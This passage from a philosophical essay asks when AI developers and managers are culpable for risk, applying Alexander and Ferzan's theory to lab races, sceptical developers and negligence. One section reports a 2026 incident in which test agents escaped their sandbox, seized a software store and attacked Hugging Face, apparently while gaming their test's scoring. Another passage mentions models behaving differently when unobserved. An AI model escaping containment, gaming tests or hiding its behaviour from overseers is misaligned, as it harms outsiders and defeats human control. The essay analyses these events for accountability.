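Alexander considers only a person's beliefs, not the evidence for them, so on that view a researcher who believes in 18 per cent because believing in 21 would cost her a fortune is as innocent as one who reached the figure by careful study. It therefore matters whether she really believes it. One sign is whether she can say in advance what would make her leave. Carlsmith says he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. Such promises matter most if they name the evidence that would trigger them.

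### Working for a reckless employer

A researcher might meet Alexander's test herself and still work for a leader who doesn't. Aiding or shielding such a leader can make her a culpable aggressor too, but on the natural reading of Alexander's account, only if the assistance is itself culpable under the same test. Someone who helps a reckless person in a way she believes will make everyone safer is not culpable for helping him.

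A mechanic works for a coach company whose owner sends out drivers who haven't slept. Repairing the brakes makes every journey safer, and the mechanic does nothing wrong. But if the owner refuses to send coaches over a mountain pass until the brakes work, the same repair puts passengers on the pass with an exhausted driver, and the mechanic may be culpable for it if he knows this. And if he signs a false record to keep the inspectors away, he shields the owner.

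A safety researcher can reduce the dangers of a model that the laboratory would release anyway. She can remove the last obstacle to releasing a model that the laboratory would otherwise have held back, which makes things worse if the model still has dangers she knows about. Or she can shield a reckless leader by publishing a reassuring report she doesn't believe. Her presence alone may also reassure the public. Carlsmith worried about this, and published his disagreements with Anthropic partly so that people would not read his decision to join as an endorsement.

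Carlsmith also discusses the view that nobody should work for an organisation that does more harm than good. He says a new employee will normally strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, so the default is to stay away. But he thinks a particular person's work can outweigh this, and that some people rightly work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do more harm than good. This fits Alexander's test, which looks at what each person intends to do. His answer would not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to take part in a grave wrong even when doing so reduces the harm, and he accepts that this is a separate question from whether the consequences are good.

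Even if she culpably aided a reckless leader, the necessity condition would rule out violence against her. The laboratory could replace her, and the public could respond to her conduct by dismissing her, questioning her under oath or closing the project.

### When every laboratory reasons this way

Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, observes that people founded OpenAI to stop DeepMind from winning, then Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and later xAI to stop Anthropic. Each group of founders could sincerely claim to be the careful one.

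Some researchers who join to make AI safer may be wrong about their effect. Suppose a single laboratory working without rivals would create a 5 per cent risk. Each new laboratory lowers the risk by two points through its good practices, but raises it by five because its arrival makes everyone hurry. If three more laboratories join, and each founder notices only the two points, the risk rises from 5 to 14 per cent while each founder believes he has reduced it. On Alexander's test, all three founders are innocent because their mistake is about the facts.

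It can also happen when nobody is mistaken. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent while four laboratories race. If one drops out alone, the others continue without its good influence and the risk rises to 22 per cent. If all four slow down together, the risk falls to 5 per cent, and if one then broke ranks it would rise to 10 per cent. Each leader is right that dropping out alone would make things worse, and each has a sound justification for staying, even though the risk is four times what it would be if all four slowed down.

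If the leaders care only about safety, then with these numbers none of the four would want to speed up again once all of them had slowed down. But each lacks confidence that the others will slow down too. The race is then not a prisoner's dilemma, although writers often call it one, because in a prisoner's dilemma each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. It becomes one if the leaders also want to win. Carlsmith thinks that some companies would race ahead whatever the others did, which is one of his reasons for denying that Anthropic should simply stop.

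If that is the situation, a leader's decision to stay in the race may be blameless, but his other decisions need their own justification. A leader who believes that a joint slowdown is achievable, but refuses to join it or lobbies against it, is choosing 20 per cent over 5. On Alexander's test he would need a very good reason, and he cannot argue that the others will race anyway, because he believes that they would stop.

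In his September essay, Amodei proposes that every laboratory give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call to slow down and promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote ["Dario is right"], according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

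A leader at one of these companies can still reasonably doubt that everyone will stop. But he has less reason to think that his American rivals intend to race no matter what he does, since two of them have said publicly that they agree. Whether a company could itself be culpable when everyone in it is innocent depends on whether companies have beliefs and intentions of their own, which philosophers dispute.

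### Can safety work add to the danger?

The researcher's case rests on the assumption that her safety work makes people safer. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that it may do the opposite. They imagine a climber who is four feet up, certain to fall, and asking for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

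Their argument about AI has the same structure. They assume that a serious failure, defined as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. They expect the failure to be worse if AI is more powerful when it comes, and they expect safety measures to postpone it until AI is more powerful. If nobody should do what he expects to make things worse, it follows that nobody should work on AI safety. They present this as a puzzle about which premise to give up, and show that giving one up is harder than it looks.

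Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety methods may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety takes ever greater precision, while causing damage takes none. Optimists also argue that people can limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same fallible people must build those protections, and that some losses are irreversible.

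The most interesting reply is that it's a mistake to look only at the first failure. The example given is a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. If you can save only the village, you should, although the first explosion will then be the larger one in the town. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but point out that the example assumes the town's fate is fixed. If losing the village would lead the town to protect itself, the choice is less clear. They add that AI that seems safe attracts money, which may bring the final disaster sooner.

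As this exchange shows, the argument works only if an early, small failure would make people stop or take much more care. A climber with a broken ankle stays on the ground, but a laboratory may restart within weeks, and in that case preventing the small failure saves lives. There is some evidence that a small failure can prompt caution. The July attack by OpenAI's agents hurt nobody, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow the industry down. If better safety work had prevented the attack, he might have called for a slowdown later or not at all. But he also says that pacing does not mean halting, and letting people die as a warning to others would need a separate justification.

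A more modest worry is that safety work could raise the risk even if no failure is certain. In a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people can no longer learn how the models would behave unobserved, and that models will increasingly seem safe when they are not. If so, a safety team might test a model carefully and honestly, find nothing wrong, and so persuade its company to release something dangerous.

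A researcher who takes these arguments seriously need not be certain that they are wrong before she carries on, because Alexander weights each possibility by how probable the person thinks it is. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her team's work lowers the risk of extinction by three points, and a 30 per cent chance that it raises it by five. The expected change is

0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 5 = −0.6,

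so she believes that the work lowers the total from 20 to 19.4 per cent, and she remains innocent. If further evidence moved her to even odds, the expected change would be a rise of one point, to 21 per cent. From then on she could no longer appeal to safety, and would have to justify her work by its benefits.

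## The developer who believes there is no danger: honest error and negligence

Many AI developers, unlike colleagues who joined their laboratory to make AI safer, do not think that AI is dangerous. Suppose that Felix, a developer, has heard the warnings, thought about them and concluded that the chance of a catastrophe is practically zero. Alexander's test depends only on the risk a person believes he is imposing, so Felix has no catastrophic risk to justify under that test.

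### What the sceptics think

Some respected researchers hold views like Felix's. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades, because firms, hospitals and governments are slow to reorganise their work around a new technology, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power. However clever a system is, it can do great damage only if it controls money, machinery or weapons, and they think people have strong commercial and legal reasons not to give that control to a system they don't trust. They answer the old fear that an AI will carry out a badly worded instruction to ruinous lengths by arguing that a system that misunderstood people so badly would fail at small tasks long before anyone put it in charge of large ones.

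The sceptics call this kind of catastrophe speculative, not impossible, and they worry that drastic measures against it, such as restricting AI to a few companies, would themselves do harm. A sceptic can read the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as a small failure that engineers can learn from, though others read it as a warning. If the sceptics are right, Felix's models threaten nobody with catastrophe, so there is nothing to defend people against.

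Experts differ widely on the risk from AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at about 0.4 per cent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

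A newer survey looks more alarming. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk from AI. For 18 of these risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years, if organisations carried on as they were, was at least 10 per cent. For AI with dangerous capabilities, it was 21.5 per cent. But a catastrophe in this survey could mean more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, so a wave of fraud that ruined several banks without killing anyone might count. Felix could therefore accept many of these figures and still think the idea of extinction absurd.

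The averages also don't show how much the panellists disagreed. Saeri and colleagues give a margin of about five points on either side of the 21.5 per cent, but that describes the uncertainty in the average, and individual panellists could still have said 1 per cent or 60. The panellists saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds, which tends to bring opinions together. People who think the subject is overblown may also be less willing to spend three rounds on it. Felix disagrees with many well-informed people, as does anyone with a definite view on this question.

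### Why Alexander and Ferzan would call him innocent

But suppose Felix is wrong, and a reasonable person with his training would have seen the danger. Under the Model Penal Code, he would be negligent if his mistake was a gross deviation from reasonable care. In *Crime and Culpability*, Alexander and Ferzan deny that negligence is culpable at all, for two main reasons that Simons sets out in his review.

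The first is that people cannot control what they fail to notice. In one of the book's examples, a couple are running a bath for their small child when their dinner guests arrive. They know that the child will be in danger if they don't come back to turn off the water, but they rightly think they have plenty of time to go down and greet the guests. They become absorbed in making a good impression and forget the child, with tragic consequences. Alexander and Ferzan hold that the parents are not culpable. While they remembered the bath, they thought they were taking no more risk than parents who leave a child with a sitter. Once they had forgotten it, they could not make themselves remember it, and it is unfair to punish people for not doing what they could not do. Simons thinks that most people will see this example as strong evidence against the theory.

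The second reason is that any standard for what a reasonable person would have noticed is arbitrary. If the reasonable person knew all the relevant facts, they would have seen every accident coming, so everyone who caused one would be at fault. If that person had exactly the parents' beliefs, he or she would have forgotten the bath too. Alexander and Ferzan see no principled standard between the two. Simons thinks there is one, a reasonable person who has the parents' beliefs but also the powers of attention, reasoning and self-control that the community can fairly expect of anyone in their position.

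That works for baths, because everyone knows what looking after a small child involves. It is harder to apply to Felix, since no community has yet agreed on what it expects of people who build frontier AI. But the argument from control applies less well to Felix than to the parents, because they forgot the danger, whereas his colleagues raise it with him every week. He can't simply decide to believe in it, but he can decide to read a report, run a test or talk to a critic. If he is at fault, it is for decisions like these and not for holding the wrong opinion.

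### The same work at the next desk

Nora does the same work as Felix, but she believes it adds 10 percentage points to the risk of human extinction and carries on because she likes the salary. On Alexander's test she is a culpable aggressor. Felix is not, just as Deborah is not when she thinks all her guns are toys. If their model is lethal, Nora and Felix have contributed equally to the danger, but only Nora has lost any rights.

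Culpability accounts seem to reward developers for avoiding evidence of danger. Nora would have kept her right against defensive harm if she had never read the papers that convinced her, and Felix will lose his if he reads them, changes his mind and stays in his job. A manager who wanted to protect his staff from blame would therefore have a reason to cancel a safety seminar.

The reward is smaller than it looks, because refusing to look is also something a person chooses to do, and Alexander's test applies to that choice too. Suppose Felix is 99 per cent sure that Nora's worries are nonsense, but allows a 1 per cent chance that she is right. His believed risk is then

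0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Among eight billion people, that is an expected toll of eight million. If a week of extra testing would probably reveal the danger, he can't justify skipping it to save a week. Even if he put the risk at one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight lives, which is worth an afternoon's reading.

Alexander's test uses whatever Felix believes about the danger, so it doesn't require a reliable estimate. This answers the sceptic who objects that the argument proves too much, since anyone can multiply a wild guess by eight billion and get a frightening number. The test applies even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024, estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy because there is no record of similar events and no accepted theory from which to derive them. If Felix gives the danger no chance at all, the expected toll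 is zero and he is innocent. If he thinks it very unlikely, he still needs a reason for not checking.

So only someone with no doubts gains from ignorance, and he can't be avoiding the question to keep his rights, because he thinks there is nothing to find. The objection about incentives therefore largely fails. A complaint about fairness remains, because Nora took the trouble to find out and is worse off for it.

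### Accepting the result

Alexander could reply that the two cases differ because Nora has decided to risk everybody's life for a salary and Felix hasn't. If two nurses give patients the same contaminated injection, and only one of them knows about the contamination, few people would say that both have behaved equally badly just because the patients are equally ill. Nora's honesty with herself is admirable, but it doesn't make up for her decision to take the risk.

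The authorities may also stop Felix despite his innocence. A regulator can suspend a dangerous project without asking what its staff believe, just as a health inspector can close a kitchen without asking whether the cook knew about the rats. With millions of potential victims, the number of people at risk would favour stopping even an innocent aggressor, provided that doing so would avert the danger. The result is therefore easier to accept in the case of AI than in the case of a forgetful lorry driver who is about to hit one pedestrian.

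Alexander adds that if defenders have restrained someone who was dangerous only because of a mistake, they should tell him about the mistake and let him go. This works for the Deborah who thinks her guns are toys, because someone can show her the bullet. Felix has already seen the evidence and finds it weak, and his critics have no comparably decisive proof to show him. If he goes back to work unconvinced, he is as dangerous and as innocent as before.

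Someone who still finds this too lenient can count negligence as a fault, look for a hidden awareness of the danger, or look for an earlier culpable choice.

### Blaming him for not noticing

Those who think negligence can be blameworthy disagree about why. The legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore, in *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011), list several explanations, including that the careless person was able to notice the risk but did not, and that a defect of character kept him from noticing. Simons (2015), in *Reluctant Pluralist*, reports that Moore once doubted that negligence deserved blame but came to accept that several kinds of it sometimes do. Hurd (2016), by contrast, argues in *The Innocence of Negligence* that none of the explanations succeeds, and that making people pay for harm they caused inadvertently is a form of strict liability.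 The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2016), in *The Moral Neglect of Negligence*, complains that lawyers and philosophers regularly play down the moral importance of negligence.

Simons would blame only some careless people. A man who pays no attention to whether a woman consents to his advances, because he is thinking only of his own pleasure, shows what Simons calls culpable indifference. He has not consciously disregarded a risk, but he isn't trying to behave properly. Someone who tries to behave properly, and fails only for lack of skill or judgement, is not indifferent. On this view it matters a great deal whether Felix reached his opinion by trying to find the truth.

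The philosopher Nomy Arpaly's theory of blame suggests a way to tell when a negligent person is to blame. She holds that an act is blameworthy if it comes from ill will or a lack of moral concern, whether or not the person was thinking about what he was doing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy*, Ingram applies this to a refinery owner who is diabetic, forgetful and short of sleep. At a meeting, the owner agrees to lay off a quarter of the staff who refine kerosene. It doesn't occur to him that this endangers the rest, and an explosion later kills five of them. Ingram would ask a jury to imagine somebody with all the owner's traits, including his illness, but with proper concern for his workers. The owner is to blame if that person would have asked about safety, but not if the illness would have distracted that person too.

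The imaginary person normally shares the owner's factual beliefs, for instance about how much pressure a furnace can take. Ingram makes an exception for beliefs that result from a lack of concern. He gives the analogy of a man who cares about his friend and so will be slow to believe an unflattering rumour about him. By the same reasoning, somebody who cares about the public should be slow to believe a convenient theory that his well-paid work can't hurt them.

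To apply the test to Felix, we ask what a developer with his training, workload and colleagues would have done if he cared enough about other people. That developer might not have concluded that AI is dangerous, because a person can care about others without knowing which experts are right. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, care about the effects of AI and are sceptics. But a caring developer would have studied the question before relying on an answer. Felix is blameless if he spent a month reading both sides and found the sceptics more convincing, but he is to blame if he adopted their view after one reassuring podcast because it let him keep his job with a clear conscience.

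In another of Arpaly's examples, John absent-mindedly puts your pen in his pocket during a heated conversation. He would have left it alone if he had been paying attention, so he is less to blame than a deliberate thief. Tim also takes a pen without noticing, but he would have taken it anyway, and Arpaly thinks his distraction does nothing to excuse him. Similarly, one could ask whether Felix would stop if he came to share Nora's belief. If he would carry on regardless, his ignorance hardly excuses him on Arpaly's view. Alexander would disagree, because Felix has never made that choice, and it seems harsh to take away a person's rights for something he would have done in other circumstances.

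A culpability theorist who accepts Arpaly's view has to add a new kind of fault to Ferzan's condition. If all negligence counted, every driver who reversed without looking would lose his right not to be killed, which is a severe consequence for a moment's inattention. Limiting the new fault to indifference would cover far fewer people, and those who seem to deserve it most. But the blame would often be slight. Moore wrote that the fault of failing to see the world clearly "pales" beside that of seeing it clearly and doing wrong anyway. A developer whose indifference has kept him ignorant might therefore be liable to lose his job or pay a fine, but to nothing much worse. Finding out why he believes what he does also takes something like a trial, so this kind of fault is more useful to courts and employers than to anyone deciding in an emergency.

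### What he half knows

A person who claims not to know something may still suspect it. Alexander and Ferzan describe a courier who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his suitcase contains illegal drugs and doesn't look inside. Courts call this wilful blindness, and can treat a person who deliberately avoided the truth as if he had known it. Alexander and Ferzan find it absurd to treat a 1 per cent suspicion as knowledge. Simons defends the courts, and thinks that a courier who avoids looking because he wants to stay in the gang and keep his profits may be about as culpable as someone who is 90 per cent sure. They disagree less than it seems, because on Alexander and Ferzan's own theory the courier is reckless if he has a bad reason for running a risk he believes exists.

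Suppose Felix asks the safety team to stop sending him its test results. If he does this because he suspects that they show a danger, he is in the courier's position and is not a sincere sceptic. But he may think that the tests produce only false alarms, or the company's lawyers may have told him that anything in his inbox could come up in court. His request is therefore evidence that he suspects a danger, but not proof. If he was following the lawyers' advice, that would be stronger evidence of suspicion, since harmless results would do the company little damage in court.

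Ferzan's idea of "opaque recklessness" covers more people, including the driver who runs a red light with only a vague sense of danger. Simons compares her with a driver who takes his eyes off the road for a couple of seconds to change a CD. He isn't thinking about danger, but he would see it at once if he paused to think. If people are reckless whenever a moment's reflection would make them realise the danger, then he is reckless too, and the distinction between recklessness and negligence almost disappears. Alexander and Ferzan can answer that only the first driver actually thought "this is dangerous". Simons replies with drivers in between, such as one who feels uneasy as she runs the light but couldn't say why.

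Plenty of developers may fall in between. One says there is no danger, but his stomach tightens when a strange test result comes in, and he changes the subject. Another calls talk of extinction nonsense but has bought a remote farm in case the worst happens. Both believe there is some risk, whatever they say, and how large they believe it is determines how culpable they are. For the uneasy developer, there may be no fact about how large. But Felix would still say there was no danger if someone asked him and gave him as long as he liked to think. Opaque recklessness doesn't apply to him, and extending it to cover him would count negligence as recklessness.

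### The driver who skipped his medication

In 1955 Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure at the wheel in Buffalo, New York, and his car killed four children. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2011), Alexander argues that during the seizure Decina was no more responsible for the car than a passenger would have been. But if Decina knew when he set off that he had not taken his medication and that he ran a substantial risk of a seizure without it, then setting off was culpable, and would have been even if he had arrived safely. Alexander sees no puzzle here as long as we consider each moment at which a person acts separately.

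A person can even plan to be innocent later. Alexander imagines Molly, who wants to kill the woman who shares her cabin on a ship but can't bring herself to stab her. Molly stands across the cabin from the woman with a knife pointing outwards, knowing that the heavy sea will throw her across the room. When the ship pitches, Molly can't control her fall, but she is still a murderer because of what she did while she was in control.

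A developer could do something similar to his own beliefs. Suppose that two years ago Felix put the risk at 10 per cent, and his conscience would not let him build the model. He moved to a team of enthusiasts, stopped reading the critics and paid a coach to rid him of his doubts, expecting that this would let him build it. It worked, and he now sincerely believes there is no danger. His present work is innocent on Alexander's test, but his decision two years ago was not, because he expected it to lead him to endanger everyone and had no adequate reason for it.

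It is less clear that this makes Felix liable to defensive harm today. Alexander defines a culpable aggressor by the aggressor's current intentions and beliefs, so Felix is now an innocent aggressor who once did something culpable. Alexander can still justify harming Felix because he thinks people may use an unpunished wrongdoer to protect others. Ferzan rejects that view, but her clause 1a requires only that the aggressor "forms" a reckless intention, without specifying when, and she might say that Felix formed his two years ago and is still carrying it out.

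Few sceptics have a history like this. Ingram illustrates the limits of tracing with a climber whose rope snaps, killing her friend. If she had noticed the week before that the rope was dangerously weak and left it in her bag, one could blame her for that choice. But many careless people never made such a choice. A developer may have studied in a department where nobody took the danger seriously and then worked with people who agreed with him. Even if he missed a lecture on AI safety to go to the dentist, he saw no risk in missing it, so his history still contains no culpable decision.

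### Fraud, but not catastrophe

Many developers who dismiss the risk of extinction accept that their products do harm on a smaller scale. Suppose Felix knows that a chatbot he is about to release will help criminals defraud pensioners. A filter would prevent most of this, but he leaves it out because it would delay the launch past the end of the quarter. He is a culpable aggressor with respect to the fraud. Suppose also that the model could help someone make a weapon that would kill millions, which Felix sincerely thinks is impossible. It is unclear whether his fault over the fraud makes him liable to defensive harm so severe that only the threat of the weapon would warrant it.

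Alexander has two cases with this structure. In the first, Don is driving recklessly to get to a golf course in time for his game. He knows he may hit another car and leave its driver with cuts and bruises, but he doesn't believe anyone could die. The other driver thinks there is a slight chance of death, which Alexander sets at the same level as the risk Deborah imposes with her revolver. In the second, Doris is about to slap a man for no good reason. He has an abnormally thin skull, so the slap has a 1 per cent chance of killing him. He has told her this, but she doesn't believe him.

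Doris's victim is in slightly more danger than Deborah's (a risk of 1 in 100 against 1 in 120), but Alexander considers Doris much less culpable because she thinks she is risking only a moment's pain. He suggests that if defensive force must be proportionate to the aggressor's fault, Doris's victim might have an excuse for killing her to prevent the slap, but neither the victim nor a stranger would be justified in doing so. He leaves Don's case open, and he is not sure that culpable aggressors are entitled to proportionality at all. Ferzan's clause 1a gives a clearer answer. Neither Don nor Doris nor Felix believes that anyone might die, so none of them has even a reckless intention to kill.

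Quong objects to making the permitted force depend on the degree of culpability. Suppose Doris has a sister who believes the warning and is about to slap the man anyway. Both slaps are equally likely to kill him, so it seems unfair that he may use more force to save his life from the sister than from Doris. Alexander accepts this difference because he thinks the danger to the man is only one of the things that matter. It also matters that the sister, unlike Doris, has chosen to risk a death.

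Alexander's verdict also requires Doris's disbelief to be complete. If she thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that the man is telling the truth, she believes she is taking a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing him, and she has no good reason for the slap. She is then reckless about his life, although only slightly. Felix is in the same position if his critics have given him a small doubt about the weapon, except that he would be risking millions of lives.

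In practice the question about Felix is less pressing than the one about Doris, because a regulator can order him to hold the chatbot back until the filter works. He would lose time and money, which is proportionate to the fraud he is knowingly making possible, and the order would also keep the model away from weapon-makers while it lasted. Once the filter works, the fraud no longer justifies the order. After that, the only argument for holding the model back would be the danger of the weapon, which Felix does not believe in.

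## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: fault before and after a warning

Felix relied only on other people's arguments when he decided that AI was not dangerous. Staff at OpenAI had more to go on in the summer of 2026, because their own systems raised several alarms before the company's models attacked someone else's computers. OpenAI has published the dates, so we can ask what a person in charge could have believed at each stage.

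### The alarms before the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into software. One was a research model that it did not plan to release. The company ran the models as thousands of agents, copies that each work on a task alone, in a test environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

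METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI found the connection on 20 July.

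The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives four earlier dates that bear on what its staff knew:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using a shared software store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
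- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By the next day agents were on the internet again, and they went on to exploit a flaw in the store that nobody had known about.

OpenAI adds that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so this part of the story relies on the company's own account.

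### One decision, several states of mind

Marta, a hypothetical manager, decides whether tests like these go ahead. Her beliefs aren't meant to represent those of anyone at OpenAI. She doesn't want her agents to attack anybody and isn't practically certain that they will, which rules out purpose and knowledge. Even the victim's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The remaining possibilities are recklessness, negligence and no fault at all.

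In April Marta believes that the test environment is sealed, and she has a good reason to run the test, since a company ought to know what a model can do before releasing it. On Alexander's account she is innocent. She might still be negligent, because the people who made the test had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI has known for about a decade that models sometimes find unintended ways to score well. A careful manager who knew both facts might have asked what an agent would do with a task it could not solve.

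Suppose Marta hears about the alarm of 27 June. She may sincerely think it is just a curiosity if she learns only that agents have been leaving each other notes. But if she also learns that they are using the store to reach other parts of the network, she has to think about where they might go next.

After 5 July an innocent explanation is harder to find, though not impossible. Marta's staff have closed the hole, and she may believe that this has solved the problem. Suppose a zookeeper finds that an orangutan has picked the lock on its cage with a piece of wire, and he fits a new lock. He now knows that the orangutan can pick locks, so if he doesn't take away the wire, he is counting on the new lock being better. Marta's agents have likewise shown that they can find flaws that the makers of the software missed. If she realizes this and restarts the test anyway to keep to a schedule, she is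 reckless. If it doesn't occur to her, she is at most negligent, and on the culpability account a merely negligent person keeps their rights.

The same command can change in moral character, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a break-in would cost outsiders £40 million, and Marta's company could remove nearly all the risk by spending two weeks and £500,000 on better isolation.

| When Marta gives the order | Chance of a break-in, as she sees it | Expected cost to outsiders |
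|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 1 in 10,000 | £4,000 |
| After agents have taken over the store | 1 in 20 | £2,000,000 |
| After two weeks of work on isolation | 1 in 1,000 | £40,000 |

In the first row, spending £500,000 to avoid an expected loss of £4,000 would be excessive. In the second, she saves her company £500,000 by imposing an expected loss four times as large on people who have no say in it. The work on isolation brings her most of the way back to the first row. Alexander judges her by her beliefs, so the work does not have to succeed, but she does have to believe in it. A manager who orders new safeguards for appearances and expects them to fail is still in the second row.

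The calculation favors Marta in one respect. The company gets the saving while strangers carry the risk, so a surplus alone would not justify taking that risk. She would at least have to intend to pay for any damage.

A warning also has to reach the person who decides. One engineer may know that agents are talking to each other, another that they have reached the internet, and Marta may know only that there was an outage. All three could be innocent on Alexander's test, although the company, in a loose sense, knew everything. This result is uncomfortable, and it gives badly organised companies an advantage over well-organised ones. But the test does not protect a manager who has arranged for her subordinates not to pass on bad news, since she chose that arrangement and presumably had a reason.

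### The pause, the restart and September

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August, it announced that it had also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

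A run endangers nobody while it is paused. A manager who was reckless in July may still owe compensation or deserve a fine, but during the pause she is not imposing the risk that made her reckless.

Whoever restarted the largest run on 28 August did so two days after OpenAI had published its account of the attack, so he could hardly claim not to know what agents might do. The innocent explanation would have to be that he trusted the new precautions, and he had some grounds for that. OpenAI said that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also set a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. But it described several of the measures as unfinished, including a tool for quickly halting tests across the company. On Alexander's test, he was innocent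 if he believed the finished measures were enough for this run, and reckless if he thought it needed the unfinished ones but didn't want to wait.

On 20 September an agent escaped again. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company detected the behaviour within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If this is right, OpenAI's monitoring worked but its process for stopping the run failed. The reviewers may have done nothing wrong if they hadn't seen the alert. But it would be harder to excuse a manager who had promised a 30-minute rule while knowing that nothing would enforce it at a weekend (20 September was a Sunday).

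In July staff learned that their models were dangerous, and they could respond by building better safeguards. In September the second warning showed them that the better safeguards had failed too. Anyone who had excused the August restart because of the new precautions could not use the same excuse in October without saying what had changed. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

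A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a product launch because of a test result is good evidence that a leader takes the risk seriously, and it protects customers and anyone the model might have harmed through them. But OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July. A leader who shelves a launch but lets staff go on running the same model with internal tools has not removed the danger from internal use.

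### Does liability begin with the intention or the act?

Suppose a manager decided on 20 August to restart a run on the 28th, believing the precautions were inadequate and having no good reason to hurry. He then waited eight days without doing anything about it.

Alexander would say that he was already a culpable aggressor on the 20th. In one of Alexander's examples, Dinah intends to send a balanced rock down on somebody but has not yet done anything. On his view, her intention is enough to make her liable to preventive force. If the slightest touch will tip the rock, a rule that protects her until she acts would protect her until it is too late to save her victim. Alexander thinks an act mostly gives other people better evidence of what she means to do.

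One objection is that Dinah may change her mind, and that people should have the chance to do so. Alexander could answer that this affects how probable the harm is, and so whether force is necessary yet, but not whether force would wrong her. I think that is right about Dinah, who needs only a moment, but less convincing about the manager, who has eight days in which a colleague might talk him out of it.

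Ferzan's position on whether an aggressor must act has changed. McMahan reports that in 2005 she wrote that culpability alone was not sufficient and that she had elsewhere endorsed requiring some action by the aggressor. But in another passage of the same article, she seemed to accept that willingness to injure was enough, and McMahan suspected that she was tempted to drop the requirement. By 2012 the first clause of her condition required only that the aggressor form an intention. The second clause still requires an act, because a person cannot make others believe they are under attack just by thinking.

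On Ferzan's 2005 view, then, the manager became liable on 28 August at the earliest, or whenever he did something that counts as starting. It isn't obvious what that would be. He might have signed an order on the 24th, an engineer might have typed the command on the 28th, and the model might have become capable of breaking out a fortnight later. If liability requires an act, we have to choose one of these. Requiring only an intention avoids that choice, but then we have to establish what someone had privately decided and whether the decision was firm. A manager who means to restart if the checks go well, and to wait if they don't, has no culpable intention.

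Ferzan's 2012 clause raises a different difficulty because it concerns an intention to kill. A manager who foresees stolen passwords and a large repair bill has no such intention on either the 20th or the 28th, however reckless he is about other people's computers.

Nobody has to settle the date before stopping the manager. Criminal law generally requires an act even for an attempt (under the Model Penal Code, a "substantial step" towards the crime), but a court can order a company not to do something it is only planning. Such an order would avert the danger, so no one would need to use force against the manager under either version.

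### Negligence and recklessness in court

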